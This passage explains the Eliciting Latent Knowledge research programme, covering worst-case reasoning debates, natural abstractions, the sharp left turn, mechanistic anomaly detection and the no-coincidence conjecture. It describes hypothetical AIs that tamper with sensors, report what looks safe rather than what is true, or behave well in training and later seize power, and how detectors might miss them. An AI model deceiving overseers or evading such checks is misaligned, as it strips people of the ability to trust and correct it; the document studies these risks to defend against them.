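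Besides people's beliefs, a reporter might read other things by mistake. *Two challenges for ELK*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers an AI that models what other superintelligent AIs would conclude from its sensors. If those AIs usually agree with it, a reporter may have trouble telling their conclusions from the AI's own. An AI might also form its opinions by combining those of several specialized sub-agents. If one sub-agent was nearly always right in training, a reporter could learn to read that one alone, and would then repeat its later mistakes.

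The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that interpreters need to find more than a system's concepts. The concepts "kill" and "humans" might both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Interpreters also need to know the system's attitude to what it represents, because the same statement could be a belief, a goal or a supposition. In the SmartVault, a pattern that means "the diamond is gone" could be the predictor's conclusion about a plan or just a possibility it considered before reaching one.

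Chalmers connected this to "radical interpretation", a philosophical program from the 1970s. David Lewis's version asks how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl could work out his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Interpretability researchers are in a similar position. They can record every parameter and activation in a network, but they still need a principle for working out its beliefs from those numbers.

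### The argument in steps

Christiano and colleagues did not number the steps of their argument or say that assuming readable representations would beg the question. But their reasoning can be set out like this:

1. A solution to ELK has to work however training arranges the predictor.
2. Training could produce a predictor for which the right readout of a familiar concept is very complicated.
3. If interpreters allow readouts that complicated, some wrong readouts will look as good as the right one.
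4. Interpreters therefore need a rule for telling right readouts from wrong ones.
5. If they could fully define such a rule, it would itself be a plausible solution to ELK.
6. A proposal that assumes interpreters can choose the right readout therefore assumes a solution to ELK.

Step 1 is ARC's worst-case standard. Someone who only wants a method that usually works can reject the argument here.

Step 2 needs only a possible case. The Game of Life provides one if the objects are very large and their patterns have no short description, although ARC had not shown that gradient descent would produce such a predictor. A builder could challenge this step by arguing that every good predictor ends up with high-level concepts much like ours.

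Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2 alone, because interpreters can use more than labels to reject a readout. Christiano and colleagues mentioned that interpreters can also check whether their readings of different parts of the network are consistent, and judge from a readout's structure whether it constructs the concept from scratch. ARC knew of no set of such tests that was certain to work, but it had not proved that a wrong readout could always pass them. The belief neuron is a *simple* wrong readout, however, so interpreters could need a rule even if step 2 were false.

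Step 4 follows for anyone who wants a guarantee. Others could use whatever tests have worked so far but, as Christiano and colleagues pointed out, would not know whether those tests would still work on more powerful models.

Christiano and colleagues suggested two uses for a fully defined rule for judging interpretations of a network. Developers could train a reporter using the rule as a loss function, or they could have a program search the network for interpretations that satisfy it. But recognizing a right answer can be much easier than finding one. For example, it is easy to check that two large primes multiply to a given number, but finding those primes from the number may be infeasible. Gradient descent might similarly fail to find a reporter that the rule would accept. Applying the rule might also take too much computation, since ARC required a solution to add little to the computation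 used in training. The researchers called such a rule only a "plausible solution", which leaves room for both problems.

The argument in step 6 applies to the selection claim, that interpreters can tell the right readout from its rivals. A proposal that assumes this in every case assumes most of what ELK asks for. The argument doesn't apply to the simplicity claim. Researchers who assume that each concept is a direction in activation space have limited themselves to an easier class of predictors, but they still have to tell the diamond direction from the belief direction. ARC objects to this assumption only because it might be false, which is a problem because of step 1.

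Successful tests of a rule on many networks would also be ordinary, non-circular evidence that the rule will work on similar networks, though they would not meet ARC's standard.

### Declining a premise without denying it

Christiano and colleagues left open whether the simplicity claim was true of real networks. They found optimistic stories about how familiar an AI's thinking will be plausible, but worried that these stories "may be lacking in imagination" and that a model might reflect reality well in ways people have no language to describe. They said they did not know enough to be confident either way.

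Suppose someone is 90% sure that a future predictor will store the diamond's location in a form people can read. It makes sense for them to look for it, but they can't promise that a method that depends on finding it will work, because by their own estimate it has a 10% chance of failing. ARC could have agreed with the 90% estimate and still declined to assume readability.

According to Christiano and colleagues, people who expected alignment to work out in practice seemed to have one of two hopes. One was that ELK would be easy even for extremely intelligent AIs, perhaps because mechanistic interpretability would succeed, and that the ontology mismatch counterexample would never really come up. Some later evidence is encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) found that simple linear readouts usually recovered what its models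 knew, even when the models answered untruthfully. The other hope was that developers could manage with weaker AIs, whose tasks people can break into parts they understand, until those AIs helped find a lasting solution.

ARC wanted a method that would not depend on either hope, though it did not try to refute them. It also thought that theory could make the first hope more likely to come true, because experimenters who know how a training strategy might fail know what to measure.

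A method that works on current networks might still fail on larger ones. Christiano and colleagues gave a deliberately simplified example of a method that works on any Bayes net with fewer than 10⁹ parameters. On a realistic network, it might keep working until there were 10¹² parameters, because most of those parameters would not belong to one unified model of the world. Researchers who tested the method only on smaller networks would see no sign of the later failure.

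### What ARC would have done in practice

ARC's emergency plan was to train many reporters and heed any that reported tampering, which did not require anyone to find a readable representation. The plan would also let Christiano and colleagues try a method without worrying that it might accidentally favour the human simulator, as long as another reporter caught the problem.

Besides varying the data and the penalties, they wanted to vary the reporters' architectures and training algorithms. The labels should come from a variety of people, who might make different mistakes, and should include a small set checked with extreme care. Some reporters would learn from cautious labels with very few errors, and others from cases that were as hard as possible for a dishonest reporter, even if their labels had more mistakes.

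The researchers also wanted to train some reporters on data the predictor had never seen, so that it would be unsure what the human evaluators could detect. They would use debate and similar methods to improve the evaluators' understanding as far as possible.

With more time, the researchers would have run experiments to learn when each method worked. One idea was to train reporters on deliberately weaker data and test them against overseers who had not taken part in the training. The researchers relied heavily on having many reporters, and said that without many reporters they would probably recommend a much more conservative approach.

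Christiano and colleagues thought this combination might well work in practice for ontology mismatch and other straightforward cases. They were much less hopeful about large models that carry out learning or optimization of their own. For example, a predictor might identify the kinds of objects in a room and then train a small model to simulate how they interact. The small model could contain information that the rest of the predictor does not represent, so the reporter would have to solve a second ELK problem to extract it. The researchers thought their practical methods would almost certainly fail for sufficiently large models of this kind.

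## The dispute over worst-case reasoning

These practical methods were a fallback. Christiano and colleagues' "plan A" was to solve ELK in the worst case, so that nobody would have to hope that interpretability succeeded or that weaker AIs found a lasting solution in time.

They feared that a method that works on AIs about as capable as people might stop working soon afterwards, before anyone could develop a replacement. For example, a method that relies on AIs being unable to outsmart people could fail as soon as AIs surpassed people in a few important areas. Researchers might have little warning, because they can't easily study such failures until AIs are capable enough to cause them. Rapid progress in AI would leave even less time to develop a replacement.

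Their other reasons concerned how to do the research. They could test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one, and could think about failures that the models of 2021 were too weak to show. Aiming for a strategy that always works narrows the search, because a single counterexample rules a strategy out. They even thought such a strategy might be easier to find than one that merely works in practice, since simple invented cases are easier to reason about than real networks.

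Christiano and colleagues had heard from many machine-learning researchers that theoretical work on alignment lacks good feedback. They shared much of this concern, but thought that counterexamples provided enough feedback to make progress. If they tried to make an idea precise and couldn't, they treated the failure as something to learn from.

The research reasons for focusing on the worst case are weaker if no strategy works there, because the search would then rule out every strategy. Christiano thought there was only about a 50% chance that a solution exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The researchers replied that the work would be useful even if it failed, since it would give experimenters a list of failures to watch for and strategies to try.

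### When to assume the worst

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, thought people often confused several different reasons for assuming the worst. He separated them in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021).

One reason for worst-case reasoning is that a misaligned AI would be searching for ways to defeat the people overseeing it. If ten clever people check its proposals for hidden dangers, the AI will probably find a danger that all ten miss. The rarity of dangerous proposals doesn't protect them, because the AI is looking for those proposals.

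Gradient descent doesn't search for an AI that will harm anyone, so the risk in that case depends on how common harmful AIs are among those it could produce. If half of them were safe, there would be a 50% chance of getting a safe one. Shlegeris admitted that he had confused these two situations until shortly before he wrote the post.

The SmartVault's planner searches for plans with good-looking footage, so a reporter's rare mistakes are dangerous. But gradient descent doesn't search for bad reporters. If it were equally likely to produce any of 1,000 reporters that fit the labels, and 10 of them were human simulators, the chance of getting one would be only 1%.

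ARC's standard makes worst-case assumptions about what gradient descent produces as well as about the plans, and Shlegeris's comparison with cryptography gives a reason for this. The inventors of public-key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read all their messages. They knew such eavesdropping was unusual, but a method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works when nobody is listening, and the reverse isn't true.

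Shlegeris gave an example close to ARC's refusal to assume readable representations. Relaxed adversarial training trains a model against descriptions of situations where it might misbehave. Researchers who design it assume they have no interpretability tools, even though they expect to have some, because they want a method that doesn't need them.

A further reason is to work where effort makes the most difference. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is

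p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − h))),

where a is the amount of progress on alignment and h is how hard the problem is. A little more progress raises p at a rate of p(1 − p). This rate is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same progress is worth about 25 times as much in the first case. Researchers who expect things to go well should then work on cases that are harder than they expect. Those who expect disaster should work on easier cases, which might include the ones where representations are readable. A comment on the post pointed out that the 50% case is less attractive if everyone else is already working on it, and that easier cases may also offer more tractable work.

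Shlegeris also thought it worth preventing many unlikely failures if any one of them would cause disaster. His example was a terrorist who joins the team labelling the training data, and he guessed that there were about 100 equally plausible scenarios. If they were independent and each had a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 63%.

Mary Phuong, who commented on Shlegeris's draft, suggested dividing the arguments for worst-case reasoning into reasons to believe that things will go badly and reasons to work on cases where they do. ARC's reasons are mostly of the second kind, so evidence that most networks are readable doesn't refute its worst-case standard, though it can make the work less valuable.

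### Unlikely cases and implausible ones

Two of ARC's rules seem to conflict. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the training strategy is not allowed to fail if a predictor happens to reason with a Bayes net, "regardless of how likely that is". But the builder can win a round by arguing that the breaker's scenario is implausible, and it is unclear why that argument is allowed if probability doesn't matter.

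The rules are consistent if "implausible" means the scenario contradicts itself or training couldn't produce it. The researchers instruct the builder to ask for more details and look for inconsistencies, which supports this reading. They applied the same test to their claim that science might need more computation than gradient descent does to learn the same things. The breaker could answer "no" each time the builder asked whether people could learn some fact in a particular way, and the researchers didn't see how the builder would find a contradiction in those answers.

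Under this reading, ARC's game excludes some of the strongest evidence that a method will work in practice. If researchers trained 10,000 predictors and found a simple, correct readout for the diamond in every one, most people would expect to find one in the next predictor too. The builder couldn't use this result to win, because a predictor without a simple readout would still be possible. A proof that gradient descent always produces a simple readout would be enough.

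The builder's last option, arguing that training would produce the desired reporter after all, doesn't fully avoid the issue. Claims about what gradient descent tends to produce are usually probabilistic, and ARC's report doesn't specify how strong such a claim must be. In the first round, uncertainty about which reporter gradient descent would find was enough for the breaker to win, so in practice the burden of proof is on the builder.

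A researcher whose doctoral thesis was about worst-case assumptions commented on *Worst case thinking in AI alignment*. The researcher expected most such assumptions to make the problem impossible, and was more optimistic that assumptions based on experiments would still hold for much more capable AI. Computer science offers some support for this view. For many problems, researchers expect that no fast algorithm works on every instance, yet ordinary software can solve most of the instances people need solved.

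Another comment cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method predicts better than any other when averaged over every possible world, so none can predict well in the worst case. The reply was that it still makes sense to pursue the weaker goal of doing almost as well, in any world, as the best of a given set of alternatives. ELK's goal is also relative, since the reporter only has to avoid answers that the model knows are worse. The theorem therefore doesn't show that ELK is impossible, although ELK could be impossible for other reasons.

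The commenters also disagreed about whether the worst case is easier to work with. If s(m, x) is how well method m works on network x, then

min s(m, x) ≤ average s(m, x),

where the minimum and the average are both over the networks x. Any method that is good enough in the worst case is therefore good enough on average. But if the best available method has a worst-case score of 0.3 and people need at least 0.9, knowing that it is the best doesn't help them.

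A standard between these two would require a method to work on all but a small fraction of networks, perhaps 1 in 1,000. Software engineers similarly measure the delay that 99% of requests stay within. They can count requests, but nobody in 2021 could estimate what fraction of future predictors would have readable representations. ARC's standard doesn't need such an estimate, which is probably its best defence against the charge that its counterexamples are improbable.

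### Natural abstractions

A builder could rule out many test cases at once by showing that every good predictor uses concepts much like ours. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a reason to expect this. An abstraction keeps some of the information about a system and discards the rest. The hypothesis is that people and AIs will find many of the same abstractions useful because of how the world is structured. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Filan (2022) interviewed Wentworth about the idea and its importance for alignment.

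The formal version of the hypothesis concerns information that is relevant at a distance. Let X be the detailed state of one part of the world and Y the state of something far from it. A summary f(X) contains everything about X that helps to predict Y if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

For a gas in a sealed metal box, X includes the position and velocity of every molecule. Someone predicting what a thermometer outside the box will read an hour later can do almost as well with just the temperature of the gas. A person or neural network that can't track every molecule therefore benefits from representing temperature.

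Similarly, a diamond stays in one piece when someone moves it, so a predictor can replace an enormous number of facts about carbon atoms with a few facts about one object. If every good predictor does this, the right readout for a diamond may never be as complicated as ARC's argument requires.

The hypothesis gives less support to the claim that interpreters can select the right readout. The owner's later belief about the diamond also helps predict distant events, such as whether the police will arrive. A predictor that uses natural abstractions may therefore represent both the diamond and the owner's belief about it, and developers still have to tell the two apart.

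A predictor with enough computing power might also track details that people have to ignore, and some human concepts may not be natural abstractions. Filan and Wentworth discussed such concepts in the interview. The concepts needed for ELK are fairly ordinary, though, because ARC asked only narrow questions.

It is also hard to find out which concepts another mind uses. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) gives the example of a dog, which can't tell us whether it loves its owner or even whether it has a concept of a human being. Researchers might learn more about an AI by examining its internal representations, but the paper warns that this could fail because the idea is incoherent, the engineering is too hard, or an uncooperative AI defeats the attempt.

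Christiano and colleagues found optimistic stories about familiar concepts plausible, so their dispute with Wentworth was largely about what a training method may assume. Wentworth also wanted to avoid relying on an untested assumption. He hoped to find out which representations different systems converge on, test this on existing systems, and prove theorems that extend the results to new ones. ARC's builder could legitimately use a suitable theorem, because it would show that some of the breaker's predictors can't arise. Until someone proves one, a builder who relies on natural abstractions is assuming something that may only be probable.

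### Relying on one premise

The danger of relying on a probable premise depends partly on how many systems rely on it at once. Suppose there are 100 AI systems, and each is safe if a premise about its own representations is true and fails if that premise is false. Each premise is 90% likely to be true. The table compares ways of protecting the systems, counting only failures caused by false premises.

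| How developers protect the systems | Average number that fail | Chance that all fail | Chance that none fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate, independent premise for each system | 10 | Practically zero | About 0.003% |
| One premise shared by all the systems | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| Two independent shared premises, either of which is enough | 1 | 1% | 99% |
| A method that works without such a premise | 0 | 0% | 100% |

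The first two arrangements have the same average number of failures. With separate premises, some systems almost certainly fail, but the others keep working and people can learn from the failures. With a shared premise, there is a 10% chance that all the systems fail together, leaving no safe system to help.

A claim about how neural networks represent the world is likely to be a shared premise, because developers train many networks in similar ways. Running several reporters on each network wouldn't help if they all depended on that claim. The danger is greatest if the claim holds for smaller networks and fails only for larger ones, because years of success with the smaller networks would encourage people to rely on it.

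The third row shows that a worst-case method isn't the only way to reduce the danger. Developers could combine methods that depend on different premises, although independent premises may be hard to find. For instance, a network strange enough to have no readable representations might also fail to generalize honestly from easy questions.

The fourth row leaves out the difficulty of finding such a method. Suppose research on the worst case has a 20% chance of success, and developers will rely on the shared premise if it fails. The chance that every system fails then falls from 10% to 8%. If the same researchers could instead develop a test that detected a false premise half the time, and developers could then stop safely, the chance would fall to 5%, so the worst-case research would be the better choice only if its chance of success were above 50%. Doing both would reduce the risk to 4% if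 the two efforts succeed or fail independently.

These numbers are invented, but they show what each side needs to argue. ARC's case is strongest if a false premise would be hard to detect in time, as Christiano and colleagues feared, while the case for experiments is strongest if failures appear gradually and in systems that developers can still control.

### Whether ELK is the hard part

Christiano and colleagues used the example of an AI called Cakey to show how ELK could fit into a larger plan. Cakey's developers train it to make delicious cakes, and they score each one from 1 to 10. Cakey eventually becomes intelligent enough to seize power and force people to give every cake a 10. To avoid this, ARC would search for instructions that allow people with AI assistants to make cakes as good as Cakey's. The best instructions might include a model of the world that nobody understands, and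 a solution to ELK would translate it into facts such as whether people are alive. People could then score possible futures by whether humanity stays safe and free to make its own decisions. Developers would use these scores to train a new AI.

The researchers thought that ELK contained much of the difficulty of this plan. They acknowledged that the plan was not a complete solution to alignment, because the new AI might behave well in training and seek power afterwards. They hoped that similar techniques would help with that problem, because it also requires training to favour an honest AI over a dishonest one that performs equally well.

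Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in 2022 that ELK and many other research plans neglected a harder problem, which he called the "sharp left turn". He expected that an AI's capabilities would at some point suddenly extend far beyond the situations in its training, while whatever had made it behave well would not. Much of the new capability might not come from gradient descent, just as people's technical knowledge comes mostly from culture and not directly from the evolution of their genes. A reporter trained alongside the earlier AI might not be able to follow the change.

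Soares imagined researchers scanning mammals' brains throughout their evolution. They decode the visual cortex and find instincts for hunger, but no animal yet has the concept of reproductive fitness, the quantity that natural selection favours. The researchers plan to deal with that concept once the animals are intelligent enough to understand it. By then, the animals' concepts may have changed so quickly that the old methods can't read them. A reporter that could still interpret such an alien mind might itself have to be extremely capable.

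Christiano replied that developers would update the reporter as the predictor changed, so it would not be a separate AI trying to decode an unfamiliar mind. For each training step, he asked how to get from a good reporter before the step to a good one after it. He agreed that capabilities could come from elsewhere, including trial and error after deployment, and said that ARC regularly considered such cases. Some raised real problems, but none seemed to him to defeat the whole approach. He wanted Soares to describe a particular computation that would keep working in new situations while an honest reporter for it failed.

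Wentworth thought this request might exclude the most important difficulties. If the hardest part of alignment is describing the problem concretely and accurately, researchers who work only on problems they can already describe will keep missing it. He thought they should instead look for what many failed strategies have in common, even before they can describe it precisely.

Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant examples that showed where a particular approach would fail, not formal ones, and he was happy to look for a deeper pattern in them. But he saw no set of failures that required the sharp left turn as an explanation, because alignment strategies were already failing for simpler reasons. Wentworth had also complained that ARC's approach would ignore dangers nobody had thought of yet. Christiano compared this to telling a cryptographer not to bother with eavesdroppers who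 secretly replace people's messages, because the real difficulty is that security is hard. He admitted that the comparison was not a fair summary of Wentworth's view. One reader responded that cryptographers can also overlook attacks that their model of the situation leaves out, such as those using a quantum computer.

Another ARC researcher said that Soares had misunderstood the purpose of ELK, which was to help choose a goal that would be safe for an AI to pursue. The sharp left turn instead concerned whether the AI would really pursue that goal. This distinction limits what ELK can accomplish but does not show that ELK is a poor research target. Soares's objection is strongest against anyone who expects ELK to solve alignment alone, which ARC did not claim.

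The interpretability researcher Tom McGrath found much of the later work on solving ELK not particularly useful, and thought it had often reinvented existing techniques, such as sparse probing, which looks for a small number of neurons that represent a concept. He suggested pursuing the central problem through a more tractable project, such as extracting new scientific knowledge from a model like AlphaFold. Of the conceptual work in alignment, he was most excited by natural abstractions and debate.

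His suggestion would have an advantage over ARC's game, because scientists could check the extracted knowledge in a laboratory. But they might not learn how to choose between two readouts when no experiment can determine which is right, and ARC designed ELK to study that case.

### Facts the predictor does not work out

A perfect direct translator can report only what the predictor represents. *Is ELK enough?*, a write-up of joint work with Wentworth, Alex Flint and Rob Miles, describes predictors that could forecast perfectly without tracking the diamond.

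In its first example, a plan permanently replaces the data from every sensor with what the sensors would have shown if the SmartVault had done nothing. The forecast no longer depends on the physical diamond, so to save computation the predictor stops tracking it and uses the same variable for the diamond in the false footage. When asked "Is the diamond in the vault?", even the direct translator answers "yes" whatever happens to the real diamond, because the predictor has only one diamond variable.

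The owner could instead ask whether someone has tampered with the sensors. The predictor has to represent the answer, because it can stop tracking the diamond only if it predicts that the real sensor data will never return.

This question also fails in the second example, where the plan is to build an AI more intelligent than the predictor. The predictor can't predict what the new AI will do, but it can predict that the footage will look normal, much as someone playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can predict the result without predicting his moves. It therefore may not work out whether the new AI will tamper with the sensors. The owner would have to ask whether the plan creates an AI that *could* tamper with them. There may be many more cases like this, each needing its own question.

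Neither example is a failure of ELK as ARC defined it, although the owner loses the diamond in both. The diamond's location makes no difference to the best forecast, so the predictor doesn't meet ARC's conditions for knowing it. The existence claim is false for these predictors, and no readout could recover the location.

In the comments, one reader asked how this could lead to disaster, since an AI can't carry out a hidden plan using information it doesn't have. The author replied that the planner, which chooses the actions, might be separate from the predictor and could have information about the plan that the predictor had never needed to work out. The reader had been imagining a single network with three outputs, for predicting, planning and reporting, in which the reporter would have access to most of the planner's information.

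The author accepted that the examples wouldn't really apply to such a network, and described the post as basically a hardness result for ELK without access to the planner. This is a substantial qualification for ARC's SmartVault, where a search procedure chooses among plans by their forecasts. The search may have no knowledge of its own to report, but it can still select a plan that loses the diamond in a way the predictor never infers, because that plan's footage looks best. The owner can reduce this risk by rejecting any plan for which the reporter can't give a clear account of the sensors, though this would also reject some good plans.

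### What the labels can determine

Another objection is that no automatic method could do what ARC wanted. *Implications of automated ontology identification* considers a method that learns from a limited set of easy, objective questions and then answers harder ones reliably. If the right answers to some of the harder questions depend on human values, it is unclear where the method could learn about those values, because the developers deliberately left questions about them out of the training set.

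This dependence can arise because people extend their concepts when they meet something new. Someone who has always known what "the same person" means may have to decide how to apply it to a perfect copy, and the decision may depend on what they care about. Their past use of the phrase might not determine the decision.

A comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification* gives a simpler version of the argument that doesn't appeal to values. Two settings can give the method exactly the same labels and other information but differ in the right answer to some new question. For example, a plan might move the diamond into a hidden compartment that never appeared in training, and the owner might count the compartment as part of the vault in the first setting but not in the second. The method can't distinguish them, so if it must never wrongly answer "yes", it has to answer "no" in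 both, which is wrong in the first. A method that guarantees safety this way therefore can't also guarantee a correct answer to every question.

ARC's restriction to narrow questions removes many of these cases, because the reporter may answer either way when the owner's words leave the answer unclear. It could also answer "ambiguous". The planner would then look for a plan that clearly keeps the diamond safe, such as one that leaves it on its pedestal. It wouldn't need to know whether every arrangement of atoms counts as a diamond, as long as some good plans are clear cases.

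The argument from limited labels is harder to answer when the question is clear to people but the labels still fit two interpretations, such as "the diamond is safe" and "the diamond looks safe to a person". But ARC's method can also examine the predictor's computation, and ARC assumes that the predictor can forecast how people would answer questions about hypothetical cases. If someone asked the owner whether a stolen diamond would be safe as long as the camera still showed it, she would say no. The predictor may therefore already contain the information that distinguishes the two interpretations. However, a human simulator can also predict this answer and still report that the diamond is safe when someone has stolen it without the owner noticing. Developers need a training method that makes the reporter apply what the owner means by "safe" to the predictor's information about the actual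 vault, and the argument doesn't prove that this is impossible.

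## After 2022: what the Alignment Research Center assumed instead

The direct translator and the human simulator can both give consistent answers, but for different reasons. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were probably most excited about approaching ELK by examining these "reasons", although they admitted that the idea was vague.

Suppose people believe that a diamond in the room after 10 minutes will probably still be there after 11. A reporter's answers should usually fit this belief. The direct translator's answers fit it because something in the predictor keeps objects in place. A very simple predictor might have one neuron for the diamond being there at 10 minutes, another for 11 minutes, and a strong connection between them. The human simulator's answers fit the belief because it searches for a story that would make sense to a person who saw the footage.

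Developers could therefore train a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and prefer simple reasons or reasons that depend on the predictor. They could also estimate how much more likely they would be to find such a reason for a correct translator than for a random reporter. The human simulator would do badly on this test, because its search for consistent stories already explains why its answers are consistent. But nobody had defined "reason" precisely enough to try either approach.

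Over the next year, ARC moved almost entirely to this approach. In November 2022, Christiano described the resulting plan in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The plan started with the question of why the predictor forecasts footage of a safe diamond, rather than with a reporter.

### Catching tampering without locating the diamond

In the SmartVault, the plan has four steps:

1. Developers collect situations in which the diamond appears safe and really is safe.
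2. A program finds an explanation of why the predictor so often forecasts a safe-looking diamond in these situations. The explanation can use only the network's parameters and the kinds of input it receives.
3. When a new plan's forecast shows a safe diamond, the program checks whether the same explanation covers it.
4. If it doesn't, the program flags the plan and the planner rejects it.

In the predictor's forecasts, millions of pixels form a picture of a diamond, the views from different camera angles are consistent, and the picture hardly changes over time. A pattern this specific needs an explanation. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms.

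Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The footage would normally look the same in both frames because the arrangement of atoms is stable, but here it looks the same because the thief built an object to match the diamond. Christiano argued that even a copy with every atom in the right place would be an anomaly. Atoms in a diamond normally stay put because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas the theft was a huge disturbance that the thief engineered to leave the same arrangement.

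ARC hoped to do without a representation hypothesis by relying on explanations that a program could check, even if people couldn't understand them. Nobody would have to find the predictor's variable for "diamond" or translate it into human terms. A predictor that used fields or something stranger would have a different explanation.

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. The mechanistic method flags an input only when the network handles it in a new way, regardless of how strange the input itself looks.

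### Deciding which reasons are normal

A real network may have thousands of mechanisms that make the diamond appear safe. The explanation may even include tampering, because the predictor may give tampering some small probability in the trusted situations. Developers don't know which mechanisms are bad, but they may be able to choose a number ε larger than the bad mechanisms' total share of the effect.

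Christiano's proposal considers every way of leaving some mechanisms out of the explanation. If the remaining mechanisms still account for at least 1 − ε of the effect on the trusted data, they might be the complete set of good ones. The program flags a new forecast if any such set fails to account for it. The table applies this rule with ε = 0.1% and invented shares for two sets of trusted data, one with many attempted thefts and one with very few.

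| Why the diamond appears safe | Share, many thefts | Flagged? | Share, few thefts | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | No | 99.95% | No |
| The SmartVault stops a thief | 9.99% | No | 0.04% | Yes |
| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.01% | Yes | 0.01% | Yes |

When there are many thefts, the program can leave out tampering and still account for 99.99% of the effect. Leaving out the SmartVault's defences would reduce this to about 90%, so every acceptable set includes them. When there are few thefts, the program can leave out both the defences and tampering and still account for 99.95%. It then treats an honest defence and tampering as equally suspicious.

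Developers can avoid this false alarm by including more attempted thefts, but they can't include every clever defence that a powerful AI might invent. Christiano considered false alarms from such defences the more serious kind, and proposed using a second sensor to deal with them.

Suppose there is a pressure plate under the diamond. In the trusted data, the camera and the plate agree because a safe diamond affects both. When the SmartVault stops a thief in a new way, the safe diamond still affects both sensors, so the usual explanation covers their agreement. When a thief fakes both readings, the program can account for each fake separately without accounting for why they match. The program would flag only cases where the usual explanation doesn't cover the agreement. Christiano thought this could work for simple kinds of explanation, but ARC mostly set the idea aside until it better understood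 what an explanation was.

He hoped that the same method would catch an AI that behaves well in training because it is waiting for a chance to seize power. Such an AI's forecasts vary with its beliefs about the world during training, but with its strategy when it turns on people. The AI could be pursuing the same goal in both cases, so whether the reason for its forecasts has changed depends on how finely the explanation divides its reasoning.

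### Heuristic explanations

Christiano did not expect anyone to be able to prove that a complicated predictor keeps diamonds in place, so ARC wanted a heuristic explanation, a formal argument that makes a behaviour unsurprising without proving that it must occur. *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a 2022 paper that Filan (2023) discussed with its co-author Mark Xu, set out the problem of making such reasoning precise. The presumption in its title is that two quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

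For example, let x, y and z be random bits, each equal to 1 half the time. A tiny circuit sets A to 1 if x and y are both 1, and sets B to 1 if y and z are both 1. A and B are therefore each 1 a quarter of the time. If they were independent, both would be 1 in

1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16

of cases. Someone then points out that both depend on y. A and B are both 1 exactly when all three bits are 1, so the revised estimate is

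1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

The shared bit explains why A and B coincide twice as often as the first estimate predicted. In a large network, someone might later point out another connection that changes the estimate again, whereas a valid proof can't be overturned this way. Pictures from two cameras that show the same diamond also match far more often than independent pictures would, and the explanation would have to identify what the forecasts of those pictures share.

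Mathematicians already rely on arguments like this. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13), but most mathematicians believe it because there would be infinitely many if primes were scattered independently at their known density.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's plan would fail if a network could do something very surprising for no reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, he would expect someone to be able to explain why.

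The Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated a precise version of the no-coincidence principle for circuits in 2023 and published it in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. Each circuit takes 3n bits as input and outputs 3n bits. It is reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

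There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit shuffled strings at random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is roughly

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

When n is 3, there are 64 such inputs, and the chance is about 1 in 5,000. When n is 10, the chance is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. But some circuits have P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has P because it turns final zeros into final ones.

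The conjecture is that there is a checking program, V, that takes a circuit and a string of advice about it. V has to run in polynomial time, so its running time can't grow faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. It also has to meet two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some advice makes V accept. The length of this advice is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit.
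- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice is meant to identify the structure that gives the circuit property P. V may accept some circuits that don't have P, because a reasonable heuristic argument can still reach a false conclusion. If the second condition covered every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a claim about proofs that most computer scientists think is false.

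### Another assumption about structure

ARC had declined to assume that networks store facts in a readable form, but it now relied on the conjecture, another unproven assumption about their internal structure. A preface to *A computational no-coincidence principle* described ARC's belief in the conjecture as "at least partly load-bearing" for the whole agenda.

But the new claim assumes much less about the form of that structure. An explanation could involve any kind of structure, including kinds that people might not understand. ARC explicitly avoided assuming that networks represent features linearly, and thought it unsafe to assume that people would understand the structures that matter for safety.

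The conjecture is broader than a claim about what trained networks usually contain, because it covers every circuit with property P, including any that an adversary designs. If it is true, any circuit with P that the breaker in ARC's game chooses has P for a reason V can check.

The conjecture is precise enough to be disproved, though not easily. A single strange circuit wouldn't disprove it, because V could have that circuit on a list of exceptions. The ARC researcher Eric Neyman suggested that a disproof might show that every possible V misses some circuit, without identifying which one. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proved that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. If that assumption holds, disproving one of the stronger versions would also disprove the original.

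The conjecture may be impossible to prove. ARC thought that, if true, it was probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has P by chance. Neyman reported that in experiments with small circuits, the ones with P had very obvious structure, but this is weak evidence about large circuits.

Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if P turned out not to be rare among random circuits. If the conjecture were false for reasons to do with explanations themselves, ARC might lose confidence that neural networks could be explained and turn to other research.

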